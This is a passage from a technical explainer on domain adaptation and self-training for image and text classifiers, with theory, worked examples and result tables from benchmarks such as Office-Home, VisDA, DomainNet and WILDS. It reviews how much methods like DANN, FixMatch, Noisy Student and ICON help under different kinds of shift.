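where $\mu$ is the share of images that an alteration could carry into another class. In this formula $c$ also cannot exceed 1 divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class. A teacher that is wrong on 30 percent of every class therefore has a $c$ of at most 10/3. Even if the classes never overlap, the formula guarantees only that the student's error is at most 25.7 percent. If 1.5 percent of images can cross into another class, the guaranteed improvement disappears. A teacher that is wrong on 10 percent of every class, with $c = 10$ and no overlap, gets a much better guarantee of 2.2 percent. The theorem describes the best possible solution, which real training may not find.

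An experiment by Sohn and colleagues also shows how much the initial labeled images matter. They gave FixMatch one labeled image per class on CIFAR-10. The median accuracy was 78 percent when those images were the most typical of their classes, and 10 percent, the same as random guessing, when they were outliers.

### One teacher's errors shrink and another's grow

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unlabeled slides, half of which show tumors, and the teacher labels 700 correctly. The slides fall into groups of five that look alike and belong to the same class, and the student must give every slide in a group the same label. The student then fits the pseudo-labels best by giving each group its majority label.

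If every slide has an independent 30 percent chance of a wrong label, the majority is right in 84 percent of groups of five, so the student's expected accuracy rises from 70 to 84 percent. With groups of eleven, it would be 92 percent. Heavy alterations can help partly because they connect more images of the same class into larger groups, as long as they do not also connect images of different classes.

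Suppose instead that 375 of the slides are tumors with an unusually pale stain. In each group of pale tumors, the teacher calls four out of five normal, 300 in all, and it labels every other slide correctly. Its accuracy is again 70 percent. But the majority label is wrong in every group of pale tumors, so the student misses all 375 and its accuracy falls to 62.5 percent. If this student becomes the next teacher, the next student will have no correct labels for pale tumors. The original teacher also violates the first assumption of Wei and colleagues, because it mislabels 60 percent of the tumors, though only 30 percent of all slides. Without target labels, the hospital cannot tell which kind of teacher it has.

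A confidence threshold will not remove these errors if the teacher labels pale tumors as normal with high confidence, and training on the wrong labels increases that confidence. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduced it with *mixup*, which trains the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, and makes its predictions less confident. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, mixup lowered the error from 11.4 to 7.2 percent. With 500 labels the error was still 32.1 percent, so they also put a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch.

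In domain adaptation, those true labels come from the source, which may contain no pale tumors. Training on them can keep the model accurate on the source without correcting its mistakes on the target. Errors from a shortcut learned in the source, such as relying on slide background, are often systematic in this way (see the section on learned shortcuts).

### When the shift is gradual

A large shift can leave the first classifier too inaccurate to label the target data. If the shift happened in small steps, and unlabeled data exist from the intermediate steps, self-training can adapt the classifier one step at a time. Suppose a classifier separates two classes at −1 and 1 with a boundary at 0, and both classes move 0.8 to the right at each step. After one step they are at −0.2 and 1.8, so the old boundary still labels both correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 0.8. After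 the second step the classes are at 0.6 and 2.6, and the new boundary also labels both correctly. The original boundary would put both classes on the same side, so self-training on the final data alone would start with one class mislabeled.

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved an upper bound on the loss from this procedure. The bound requires that, at every step, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a clear margin and each class shifts by less than that margin. The classes must also stay equally common, and the inputs must not be too large on average. Even under these conditions, the bound at least doubles with each step, and it quadruples if the classes shift by half the margin each time. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially, and they showed that self-training can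 double the loss even when there is no shift.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained a network to classify gender in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Rotated digits gave a second test:

| Target accuracy (%) | Portraits | Digits rotated by up to 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| Self-training on the target alone | 76.9 | 33.0 |
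| Self-training on all unlabeled images at once | 78.9 | 38.0 |
| Self-training step by step | 83.8 | 87.9 |

The third and fourth rows show that the order of the data matters. How the data changes at each step also matters. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the gradual rotation with a growing share of fully rotated digits, accuracy was only 33.5 percent. The overall mix changed slowly, but the fully rotated digits were still far from anything the model could label.

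Hard labels and regularization (limits on the network that discourage overfitting) were important too. Without regularization, accuracy on the portraits fell from 82.6 to 76.5 percent. An unregularized model whose predictions already match its own labels can lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, which doesn't change any predictions.

### Why regression is different

Pseudo-labeling changes a classifier partly by rounding its predictions. If a prediction of 80 percent "tumor" passes the confidence threshold, it becomes a label of 100 percent, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference. A model that predicts a village's wealth index as 0.8 has no class to round to. If the label is also 0.8, the squared error is zero and the model doesn't change. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) defines self-training for a general loss, which allows numerical labels in principle,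 but the old model already fits those labels perfectly unless something else changes.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes self-training in linear regression. With at least as many unlabeled examples as features, ordinary least squares fitted to its own predictions returns the same model. With fewer examples than features, each refit on fresh data loses part of the model, which can help if noise disappears faster than signal. For example, with twice as many features as examples and a signal in a direction with 25 times the variance of the others, each round keeps about 96 percent of the signal and halves the error from the original label noise. But after twenty rounds, less than half the signal is left. The total error can therefore fall in early rounds and rise in later ones.

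Ordinary regression networks also output a single number without a probability, so there is no confidence score to compare with a threshold. Sagawa and colleagues did not run plain pseudo-labeling on their wealth-prediction task because it has no direct equivalent for regression, but they did run FixMatch and Noisy Student. Those methods can still train a model to predict the same number for altered copies of an image. But if every prediction in a new country is 0.3 too low, the predictions for those copies will match and still be 0.3 too low.

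## How large are the gains on the classic benchmarks?

Much of the reputation of feature matching and self-training comes from results on a few image collections that researchers assembled before 2019. Each collection contains the same classes in two or more visual styles, so one style can serve as the source and another as the target. Early gains were often large, including 24 points on one pair of digit collections and 47.5 points for the winner of a 2017 contest. When other researchers later gave every method the same tuning, the gains on images of everyday objects were much smaller.

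### Five benchmarks and their early results

The digit collections are the simplest benchmarks. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits and look much alike. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, with cluttered backgrounds and many typefaces. MNIST-M is MNIST with the digits blended into patches of color photographs. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that a common set of five such collections has about 100,000 images.

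Office-31 has 4,110 photographs of 31 kinds of office object, such as keyboards and file cabinets. Of these, 2,817 come from Amazon's product pages, 498 from a high-resolution camera and 795 from a webcam. *Domain Adaptation by Mixture of Alignments of Second- or Higher-Order Scatter Tensors* (2016) reports that both cameras photographed only five objects per class. Adapting from one camera to the other is therefore easy. In the original DANN experiments, DANN raised accuracy over the source-only model from 96.1 to 96.4 percent when adapting from the high-resolution camera to the webcam, and from 64.2 to 73.0 percent when adapting from Amazon to the webcam.

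Office-Home is larger, with about 15,500 images in 65 classes. *A Survey on Visual Transfer Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) describes its four styles as artistic depictions, clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs. Musgrave and colleagues collected results on Office-31 and Office-Home from 49 conference papers. On the Office-Home transfer with the widest gap, the best method beat the source-only model by an average of 28.1 points in papers from 2018 and 32.5 points in papers from 2021.

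*VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) tests adaptation from computer graphics to photographs. Its 152,397 labeled source images, in 12 classes, were rendered from 1,907 3D models seen from many angles. The targets are 55,388 objects cropped from photographs and 72,372 cropped from YouTube videos. Contestants could tune on the photographs, but the final test used the videos. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, recognized 28.1 percent of the photographed objects after training on the renderings. DAN, a feature-matching method with a more flexible measure of difference than CORAL's, raised this to 51.6 percent. Accuracy on bicycles rose from 3.7 to 47.4 percent, but accuracy on cars fell from 52.2 to 31.9 percent. Better networks gained as much or more. *Generate To Adapt* (2017) raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network that is still widely used, from 40.2 to 69.5 percent.

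DomainNet is the largest of the five, with 569,010 images in 345 classes. Its six styles are photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and doodles from an online drawing game. Peng, Huang and colleagues built it because scores on the older benchmarks had little room left to rise. Many methods were near 90 percent on Office-31, and one had reached about 99 percent on digits.

| Early results, target accuracy (%) | Source-only | Adapted | Fully labeled ceiling | Relative gain |
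|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M, DANN | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | +56% |
| SVHN to MNIST, DANN | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | +43% |
| Office-31, Amazon to webcam, DANN | 64.2 | 73.0 | – | – |
| VisDA, renderings to photographs, DAN | 28.1 | 51.6 | 87.3 | +40% |
| DomainNet, average of 30 transfers, DANN | 17.8 | 19.1 | 58.0 | +3% |

DomainNet, in the last row, stands out. It has far more classes than the other datasets, and Peng, Huang and colleagues tested whether that was the reason. They adapted from paintings to photographs, starting with 20 classes and increasing to 345. All the methods did well with few classes and got worse at different rates as the number grew. Self-ensembling, a form of self-training in which the teacher is a running average of past students, was the best method with few classes and the worst with more than 150.

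The same method had won the VisDA contest, which has 12 classes. But when Peng, Huang and colleagues pooled five of DomainNet's styles as the source and adapted to the sixth, it averaged 16.1 percent, while a source-only model with a much smaller network scored 32.9. With hundreds of classes, the first pseudo-labels are probably wrong too often for self-training to correct them. The experiment also kept each method's original settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop. Feature matching didn't help either. DANN scored 32.6, which is within normal variation between runs of the source-only score. A related method, JAN, scored 29.6, a larger drop than that variation would explain.

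### The same tuning for every method

Researchers who propose a new method rarely rerun the old ones. They usually copy the published score for DANN, which may come from a few attempts years earlier, and compare it with their own carefully tuned method. Musgrave and colleagues instead reran the algorithms from 20 papers. Every run on Office-31 and Office-Home started from the same kind of ResNet-50, already trained on the source. They tried 100 random settings for each algorithm on each transfer, then trained four more models with the best settings. They used target labels to choose those settings, so the results are close to the best that each algorithm could do.

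On the Office-Home transfer with the widest gap, the best method beat the source-only model by 12.7 points, compared with 32.5 in the 2021 papers. On Office-31, the lead was 16.4 points instead of 26.5. The lead over DANN shrank proportionally more, from 20.3 to 7.9 points on Office-Home and from 15.7 to 5.6 on Office-31. Averaged over all transfers, the best method gained a little over 7 points on each benchmark.

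Seven of the 29 variants in the comparison had a lower average on Office-Home than the source-only model, although three of them were within half a point of it. Simple methods often beat complicated ones. For example, training the model to be more confident on target images, with no other change, scored 66.7 percent on Office-Home, compared with 66.0 for CDAN.

Equal tuning did not shrink every gain. From MNIST to MNIST-M, DANN scored 93.8 percent, compared with 57.7 for the source-only model, a larger gain than in the original paper. The ranking of methods also varied by benchmark. MCC, which trains the model not to split its predictions between similar classes, was the best method on the object benchmark Office-Home with 69.8 percent, but reached only 63.1 on the digit benchmark MNIST-M. STAR scored 95.0 on MNIST-M but 56.2 on Office-Home, 6.4 points below the source-only model, so choosing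 a method for its results on digits could make an object classifier worse.

Two standardized comparisons followed in 2024, *UDA-Bench* (2024) and *SKADA-Bench*. In the second, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) chose each method's settings without target labels, as a real user would have to:

| Average target accuracy (%) | Source-only | DANN | Best method | Fully labeled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
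| Office-31, Musgrave and colleagues | 81.3 | 86.7 | 88.7 | – |
| Office-31, Lalou and colleagues | 77 | 79 | 83 | 96 |
| Office-Home, Musgrave and colleagues | 62.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 | – |
| Office-Home, Lalou and colleagues | 58 | 59 | 66 | 83 |

The two studies also differ in how they split and score the data, so tuning alone doesn't explain the gap between their rows. MCC was the best method in both Office rows from Lalou and colleagues, with a relative gain of about 32 percent on each benchmark. DANN's relative gain was 11 percent on Office-31 and 4 percent on Office-Home. These figures are slightly generous because Lalou and colleagues used target accuracy to choose a label-free rule for each method. On recordings of brain signals, where the ceiling was only 2 points above the source-only score of 54 percent, DANN scored 41 percent.

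Lalou and colleagues also tested 20 simpler methods that leave the pretrained network unchanged and adjust its features or reweight the source examples. The most reliable was a linear map that gives source features the same mean and covariance as target features. It raised accuracy from 59 to 82 percent for sorting newsgroup posts by topic and from 72 to 76 percent on a table of mushroom characteristics, but made no difference on a table of phishing websites. On Amazon reviews, where the ceiling was 73 percent, no method beat the source-only score of 70 percent, and some did much worse.

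Choosing settings without target labels can lose more accuracy than adaptation gains. In the Office-Home task of adapting from artistic images to product pictures, the best model that Musgrave and colleagues trained for this part of their study reached 73.8 percent accuracy. Selecting for confident predictions spread evenly over the classes gave a model with 57.5 percent, or 68.2 percent when the researchers first discarded models that had lost accuracy on the source. Selecting for tightly clustered features repeatedly gave models no better than chance, a known risk because a network that puts every image in a single cluster gets a high score. In tests by Lalou and colleagues, circular validation tracked target accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.71. This method adapts from source to target, uses the predicted target labels to adapt back, and checks the result against the true source labels.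 However, models with nearly perfect scores had true accuracies anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

Researchers still test new methods on these benchmarks. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) learn features from both domains with a contrastive loss and a DANN-style domain head, then train a classifier on the source labels. Their method improved on its baseline, a standard vision transformer, in four of six transfers on Office-31, which dates from 2010, and in five of six on Office-Home.

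### Mostly changes of style

The remaining gains are real, but they come mainly from shifts in style or appearance. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) observe in *GeoNet* that the domains in Office-31, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet typically differ in this way. Musgrave and colleagues' results show how much this matters within a single benchmark, Office-Home. MCC gained 11.6 to 12.7 points on the three transfers *to* clip art and 1.8 to 9.5 points on the other nine, with the smallest gain from photographs to artistic images. A drawing of a bicycle has the same parts as a photographed one, so a network that learns to ignore color and texture can recognize both. Ignoring style is not enough when the objects themselves differ, as they do between countries. On such shifts, Kalluri and colleagues found that methods that lead on DomainNet often do worse than the source-only model.

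The benchmarks also match the classes across domains. To build most of DomainNet, Peng, Huang and colleagues entered the same 345 class names into image search engines with the name of each style ("aeroplane painting"), so every class exists in every style. Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing wrong results. In VisDA's photographs, "person" would have had more than 120,000 images, so Peng, Usman and colleagues cut it to 4,000 to bring it closer to the other classes. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they reduce the mismatch in class proportions that makes feature matching fail, and that mismatch remains in data from a hospital or a wildlife camera.

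Pretraining gives the models another advantage. Nearly all results on these object benchmarks come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) noted that 16 of the 31 Office classes are also ImageNet classes. A network that adapts from Amazon's pictures of laptops to webcam pictures has already learned from labeled photographs of laptops. Pretraining helps the source-only model too, so it doesn't by itself exaggerate the gain. But because of it, the features of the two domains probably start out close together, which is when matching works best.

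A low baseline can exaggerate the gain. The VisDA winner's source-only model scored 45.3 percent on the video images, and its adapted model scored 92.8 percent. The next two teams started from 64.3 and 63.2 percent and gained 23 and 22 points. The winning method trained with random image alterations, noise and dropout, all of which can help without any target data, as augmentation did on the hospital slides. Some of the winner's 47.5-point gain may therefore come from better training rather than from the target data.

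Papers usually measure accuracy on the same target images that the method adapted to, instead of on new ones. This matters less than the other complaints about these benchmarks. Musgrave and colleagues compared accuracy on the two sets of images and found differences of 1.5 points on Office-31 and 0.2 points on Office-Home.

### Why synthetic images are a good use for adaptation

Defenders of these benchmarks can point to VisDA, which reproduces a practical problem well. Robotics and self-driving car developers have plenty of labeled synthetic images and plenty of unlabeled real ones. A computer can render a 3D model thousands of times with a correct label each time, but labeling real images is slow, especially when a person has to outline every car and pavement in a street scene. It is also less artificial here to assume that the synthetic and real images contain the same classes, since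 developers decide which objects to render, although they can't know how common each object will be in real use.

Adaptation has produced some of its largest gains in this setting. In the original DANN experiments, a network trained on computer-generated digits scored 86.7 percent on real house numbers. Adaptation raised this to 91.1, closing 80 percent of the gap to the ceiling of 92.2. On traffic signs, a network trained on 100,000 synthetic images scored 79.0 percent, and adding about 31,000 unlabeled photographs for adaptation raised this to 88.7, nearly half of the way to the ceiling. In VisDA's second contest, models trained on frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* had to label each pixel of dashboard-camera images. The source-only model scored 25.9 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, and the winning entry scored 47.5. The winner also combined three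 larger networks, so not all of the difference is due to adaptation.

Adaptation helped almost as much on a harder version of VisDA. Peng, Usman and colleagues had left very small images out of the photographs, and they later put about 35,600 of them back. The accuracy of a ResNeXt-152, one of the larger networks of the time, fell from 41.2 to 26.3 percent without adaptation and from 64.5 to 47.7 percent with it, so the gain from adaptation went from 23.3 points to 21.4.

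Controlled shifts can also show which changes a method corrects and which it makes worse. Lalou and colleagues tested a method that moves source points onto target points in simulated data. Accuracy rose from 66 to 82 percent, equal to the ceiling, when the appearance of each class changed, but fell from 85 to 60 percent when only the class proportions changed. Both usually change together in natural data, which would have made the two effects harder to separate.

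Every VisDA contestant started with a network pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, so none moved from synthetic to real images without real labels. Peng, Usman and colleagues say that this pretraining made the task considerably easier, and that adaptation without it was still a substantial challenge for the methods of the time. They name medical imaging and robotics as fields where a labeled dataset as large as ImageNet may not exist.

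## Do these methods work on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts?

These methods do not help on most WILDS tasks. Sagawa and colleagues tested seven methods that use unlabeled data on eight tasks, where the shift comes from differences between real hospitals, cameras, countries or customers rather than a change of artistic style. Not every method suits every task, so they compared 35 combinations with standard training. The method scored higher in five. In one of those, it led by 0.3 points, far less than the normal variation between runs. The other four were all on tumor slides and satellite images of land use.

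### Eight tasks and their unlabeled data

WILDS contains ten datasets, and Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples across eight of them. They left out code completion, because a program's text already contains the answers, and a task on genetically altered cells, because researchers in that field seldom have unlabeled images. They kept the benchmark's original labeled data. They gave the methods unlabeled examples from the target where they could, but they had none for camera traps and online comments, so they used "extra" data from elsewhere.

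| Task | Labeled source data | Target | Unlabeled data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor slides | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | Another hospital | 600,030 patches from the target hospital |
| Land use | 76,863 satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 173,208 images from the target years |
| Camera traps | 129,809 photos from 243 cameras | 48 new cameras | 819,120 photos from 3,215 extra cameras |
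| Poverty mapping | 9,797 satellite images of 13 African countries | Five other African countries | 55,275 images of the target countries |
| Wheat heads | 2,943 photos from Europe | Australia and North America | 8,997 photos from target fields |
| Molecules | 350,343 molecules | Molecules with other core structures | 517,048 molecules like the target ones |
| Comments | 269,038 online comments | The same mix of comments, scored by group | 1,551,515 extra comments |
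| Reviews | 245,502 reviews by 1,252 customers | 1,334 new customers | 268,761 reviews by the target customers |

Poverty mapping uses five different splits of the countries, and the table shows one of them.

The unlabeled data never include the test examples. For instance, the labeled patches at each hospital come from 10 slides and the unlabeled patches from 90 others. The places in the land-use test images don't appear in the labeled or unlabeled training data.

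Several of the scores are stricter than plain accuracy. Camera traps use *macro F1*, which combines how many of a species' photos the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, and counts rare species as much as common ones. Land use is scored by accuracy in the worst region, and comments by accuracy in the worst group. Reviews use the accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten customers get better predictions. Poverty mapping uses the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth in towns or in the countryside, whichever is lower.

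On the three image classification tasks and poverty mapping, every method, including standard training, trained on randomly altered images. No method used data augmentation on the other four tasks.

Sagawa and colleagues chose settings and decided when to stop training using labeled examples from a domain separate from both the training and target domains, such as a fourth hospital, 32 other cameras, or wheat fields in Asia and Sudan. This is stricter than tuning on target labels but still generous, because a real developer with labeled slides from a fourth hospital would probably train on them. The study took more than 600 training runs and 7,000 hours on graphics processors.

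### A check on DomainNet, and the results

To check whether the poor results came from poor implementations, Sagawa and colleagues also ran the image methods on DomainNet, adapting from photographs to sketches. Six methods performed roughly as the earlier literature would suggest. All except CORAL scored above standard training, although plain pseudo-labeling did so by only 0.2 points. FixMatch gained 14.3 points to reach 50.2 percent, compared with the 45.3 percent another group had published for it.

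This check shows that the code works, but it does not isolate the effect of the shift. As is common practice, settings for DomainNet were chosen using the true labels of the target training images. Settings for WILDS were chosen without those labels, and this stricter tuning could account for part of the difference in results between the two benchmarks.

The table gives scores on the target, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses. SwAV is a form of contrastive pretraining, which the section on self-supervised pretraining explains.

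| | DomainNet | Tumor slides | Land use, worst region | Camera traps | Poverty (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 34.9 (0.2) | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) | 30.6 (1.1) | 0.50 (0.07) |
| Standard training | 35.9 (0.3) | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 32.2 (1.2) | 0.49 (0.06) |
| CORAL | 33.6 (0.6) | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) | 27.9 (0.4) | 0.36 (0.08) |
| DANN | 39.4 (0.8) | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) | 31.9 (1.4) | 0.33 (0.10) |
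| Pseudo-labeling | 36.1 (0.4) | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) | 30.3 (0.4) | – |
| FixMatch | 50.2 (0.4) | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 31.0 (1.3) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Noisy Student | 39.7 (0.2) | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 32.1 (0.7) | 0.42 (0.11) |
| SwAV | 38.2 (0.4) | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 29.0 (2.0) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| Fully labeled ceiling | – | – | 58.7 (1.4) | 44.0 (2.3) | – |

Unlabeled data helped most on tumor slides, where SwAV gained 9.4 points over standard training and Noisy Student gained 4.7. Standard training varies so much on this task that, even with ten runs (the most for any dataset), its average would be uncertain by about 2.3 points. SwAV's gain is about four times that uncertainty, and Noisy Student's is about twice. Both methods also made the results more predictable, which matters to a hospital that will train only one detector. With standard training, one run could easily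 reach 75 percent and the next 89.

The other four methods lowered accuracy on the slides, three of them by 11 points or more. Accuracy at the source hospitals would not have revealed these losses. Pseudo-labeling and FixMatch both reached 91.3 percent on new patches from those hospitals, slightly better than standard training's 90.6, but only 67.7 and 71.0 percent at the target hospital. The choice of baseline also matters here. CORAL's 77.9 percent is 4 points below standard training with augmentation but 7 points above standard training without it.

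For land use, Noisy Student's relative gain was 13 percent and SwAV's was 6 percent. SwAV's 1.5-point lead over the standard model is no larger than that model's standard deviation. On camera traps, no method beat standard training, although the ceiling was almost 12 points higher. Noisy Student tied with standard training, and CORAL's relative gain was −36 percent. On poverty mapping, every method averaged lower than standard training. SwAV's correlation was 0.04 lower, which is within the variation between runs, but FixMatch's was more than a third lower.

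| | Wheat heads | Molecules | Comments, worst group | Reviews, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.5 (1.7) | 28.3 (0.1) | 66.6 (1.6) | 54.2 (0.8) |
| CORAL | – | 26.6 (0.2) | – | 53.3 (0.0) |
| DANN | – | 20.4 (0.8) | – | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Pseudo-labeling | 42.7 (4.8) | 19.7 (0.1) | 66.9 (2.6) | 52.3 (1.1) |
| Noisy Student | 49.3 (3.7) | 27.5 (0.1) | – | – |
| Continued pretraining | – | – | 65.7 (2.3) | 53.9 (0.7) |
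| Fully labeled ceiling | – | – | 69.4 (0.6) | 56.4 (0.8) |

The molecule task is to predict the outcomes of up to 128 laboratory tests, scored by average precision. DANN and pseudo-labeling each scored more than a quarter lower than the standard model, and runs vary so little that these drops are almost certainly real. On the two text tasks, most differences are about as small as the variation between runs.

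### Do the proposed explanations hold?

Sagawa and colleagues offer several explanations for these results, and their own data support some better than others.

They point out that the successful methods depend heavily on augmentation, which researchers have developed mainly for photographs. This fits the failures on wheat, molecules and text, where the methods ran without it. On wheat and molecules, for example, Noisy Student lacked the image augmentation that supplies most of the noise that makes a student differ from its teacher. But the methods also failed on camera traps and poverty mapping, where they did use augmentation. General-purpose augmentation evidently helps only when it resembles the actual shift. Random recoloring resembles a new stain, but recoloring or rotating a camera-trap photo doesn't reproduce another camera's view of the forest.

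Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, tested alterations designed for each task. For camera traps, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. For slides, they varied the colors of the two dyes that pathologists use. Without any unlabeled data, these alterations raised the score of standard training from 30.4 to 36.1 on camera traps, higher than any method in the table above. On slides, they raised it from 65.2 to 90.5 percent, almost level with SwAV's 91.4. SwAV pretraining followed by the targeted alterations reached 94.9 percent. Unlabeled slides therefore add about 4 points when the alterations already imitate the stain shift well, compared with 9 points in the original study.

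Such alterations are possible outside photography. Qu and Xie also classified astronomical objects from changes in their brightness. Only nearby, bright objects have labels, while most of the target objects are far away. Recalculating each labeled object's data as if the object were more distant raised accuracy from 61.3 to 67.5 percent. Combining this with pretraining on unlabeled objects raised accuracy to 79.9 percent.

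The failure on camera traps might instead come from the lack of target images. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that photos from other cameras differ too much from the labeled ones for methods that earlier work had tested on more similar data. This can be only part of the answer. They also say that, as groups, the labeled and unlabeled cameras are very similar, so the 3,215 extra cameras should be a reasonable stand-in for 48 new ones. With true labels, the extra photos raised the score by 11.8 points, so they contain useful information about the target. The methods also failed on poverty mapping, molecules and reviews, where they had target data. A more specific problem is that 108,452 of the extra photos, or 13 percent, show species absent from the labeled data. Self-training can only mislabel these animals as other species or, if it uses a confidence threshold, skip the photos. The ceiling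 leaves these photos out, so it slightly overstates what methods that had to use all the extra photos could achieve.

Their third explanation, mentioned in the section on self-training, is that FixMatch refreshes its pseudo-labels too often. But FixMatch beat Noisy Student by more than 10 points on DomainNet, so constant refreshing is not always harmful. The two methods also handled *batch normalization* differently. This common network component rescales features using the average and spread of the current batch. CORAL, DANN, pseudo-labeling and FixMatch normalized labeled and unlabeled images together, at least in part, while Noisy Student and SwAV normalized them separately. On slides and land use, the first four methods lost accuracy and the other two gained it, but no experiment in the study isolated the effect of batch normalization from the other differences between the methods.

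The mix of classes is a possible explanation that Sagawa and colleagues do not pursue. Half of the labeled patches show tumors, in both the training and test sets. The unlabeled patches are a random sample from whole slides, where about 95 percent of the tissue is normal. With such different mixes, matching features must cause errors. If DANN matched the features perfectly and made no mistakes on the source, it would have to call half of the unlabeled patches tumors, although only 5 percent are. It would then misclassify at least 45 of every 95 normal patches from the new hospital, which would limit accuracy to about 76 percent on a test set that is half normal tissue. DANN scored 68.4 percent and CORAL 77.9. This agreement is only suggestive, because real matching is never perfect and the study did not repeat the experiment with balanced patches. Noisy Student, which does not have to match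 features, did well despite training on the same unlabeled patches.

For the two text tasks, Sagawa and colleagues blame the lack of gains on scoring by groups. Standard models often do badly on small groups even with plenty of labeled data, so more data of the same kind may not help. The results with true labels support this explanation. True labels for 1.5 million more comments raised the worst-group score by only 2.8 points. True labels for the target customers' reviews raised the score by 2.2 points, and labels for 2.9 million reviews by other customers raised it by just 0.5. No method that has to guess those labels could be expected to gain much. But land use is also scored only on its worst region, and there true labels raised the score by 23.9 points. The gain seems to depend on whether the model does badly on a group because it has seen too little of that group's data, which more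 images can fix, or for some other reason. Sagawa and colleagues also suspect that the language model had already seen similar text in its original pretraining, which the section on language models discusses.

### What the experiments leave open

Each task used only one kind of unlabeled data, so the methods trained on about 4 million of the 14.5 million examples. The tumor experiments left out 1.8 million unlabeled patches from the source hospitals, which might have helped a network learn how images differ between hospitals. On wheat, only 9 of the 21 target sessions (a session is one field on one occasion) have any unlabeled photos, and all nine are in the United States or Mexico. The other 12 sessions, 11 in Australia and one in Canada, also count toward the score, so for more than half of the sessions the methods were not adapting to the fields they were tested on.

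The study also tested a narrow set of methods. DANN and CORAL date from around 2016, and the study included no later feature-matching method such as CDAN. All methods treated the source data as one pool, although the datasets record which camera or hospital each image came from. SwAV and continued pretraining used default pretraining settings, so careful tuning might improve their results.

The networks were also small by later standards. The image classifiers were ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both older designs, and the text model was DistilBERT, a compressed language model. The study's results may therefore not carry over to larger networks.

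### Results since 2021

*Make the U in UDA Matter* (Yue, Zhang and Sun, 2023) introduces ICON, the most complete later attempt. ICON sorts the unlabeled examples into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the source labels. It then trains one classifier to make similar predictions for two source examples if they share a label, and for two target examples if they share a cluster. A penalty keeps the two losses close together, so that training cannot improve one at the expense of the other. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize source tumors by their pale background, but the target slides cluster by cell shape. Its predictions won't match the clusters, so training will push it to rely less on the background. This works only if the clusters correspond to classes, and ICON will learn the wrong distinction if the target slides cluster by scanner.

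| Target score | Standard training | Best method in 2021 | ICON | Fully labeled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor slides | 82.0 | 91.4 | 93.8 | – |
| Land use | 34.8 | 37.8 | 39.9 | 58.7 |
| Camera traps | 32.2 | 32.1 | 34.5 | 44.0 |
| Poverty mapping | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 | – |
| Wheat heads | 50.5 | 49.3 | 52.3 | – |
| Molecules | 28.3 | 27.5 | 28.3 | – |
| Comments | 66.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
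| Reviews | 54.2 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

ICON is the first method here that avoids negative transfer on all eight tasks, and at the end of 2023 it led the public WILDS leaderboard for methods with unlabeled data. Its relative gain is 21 percent on land use and 19 percent on camera traps, so it still misses most of the available improvement. Its gains on wheat and reviews are about as large as the variation between runs. Yue and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on molecules and poverty mapping partly to the networks' lack of pretraining and partly to the clustering, since neither task has a well-defined number of classes.

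Some of ICON's success comes from older methods. The tumor model started from a network pretrained on the slides with SwAV, so ICON itself added 2.4 of the 11.8 points. On four other tasks, ICON included whichever form of self-training had worked best there before. It used none on the remaining four, where self-training had done badly. Yue and colleagues also tried other recent adaptation methods on WILDS and found that these either could not be applied to a task or did worse than standard training, which agrees with the 2021 result.

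Standard training has also improved. Qu and Xie scored 36.1 on camera traps by pasting animals onto new backgrounds, while ICON scored 34.5 with 819,120 unlabeled photos. Adding contrastive pretraining raised Qu and Xie's score to 36.9, but the pretraining images came from ImageNet, so the gain isn't evidence that unlabeled camera-trap photos help. A larger network made a bigger difference. CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on pictures and captions from the internet, scored 42.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the source labels. The older ResNet-50 reached 44.0 only with true labels for 710,668 extra photos.

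Adaptation can still improve such networks. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) adapts a smaller version of CLIP to each new camera using a few unlabeled photos from that camera. It scored 39.2 on camera traps, compared with 35.2 for standard training of the same network. L2C, an earlier method of the same kind, had also scored 35.2, so this form of adaptation had not previously beaten a well-tuned baseline. Neither method uses the large unlabeled collections that Sagawa and colleagues assembled.

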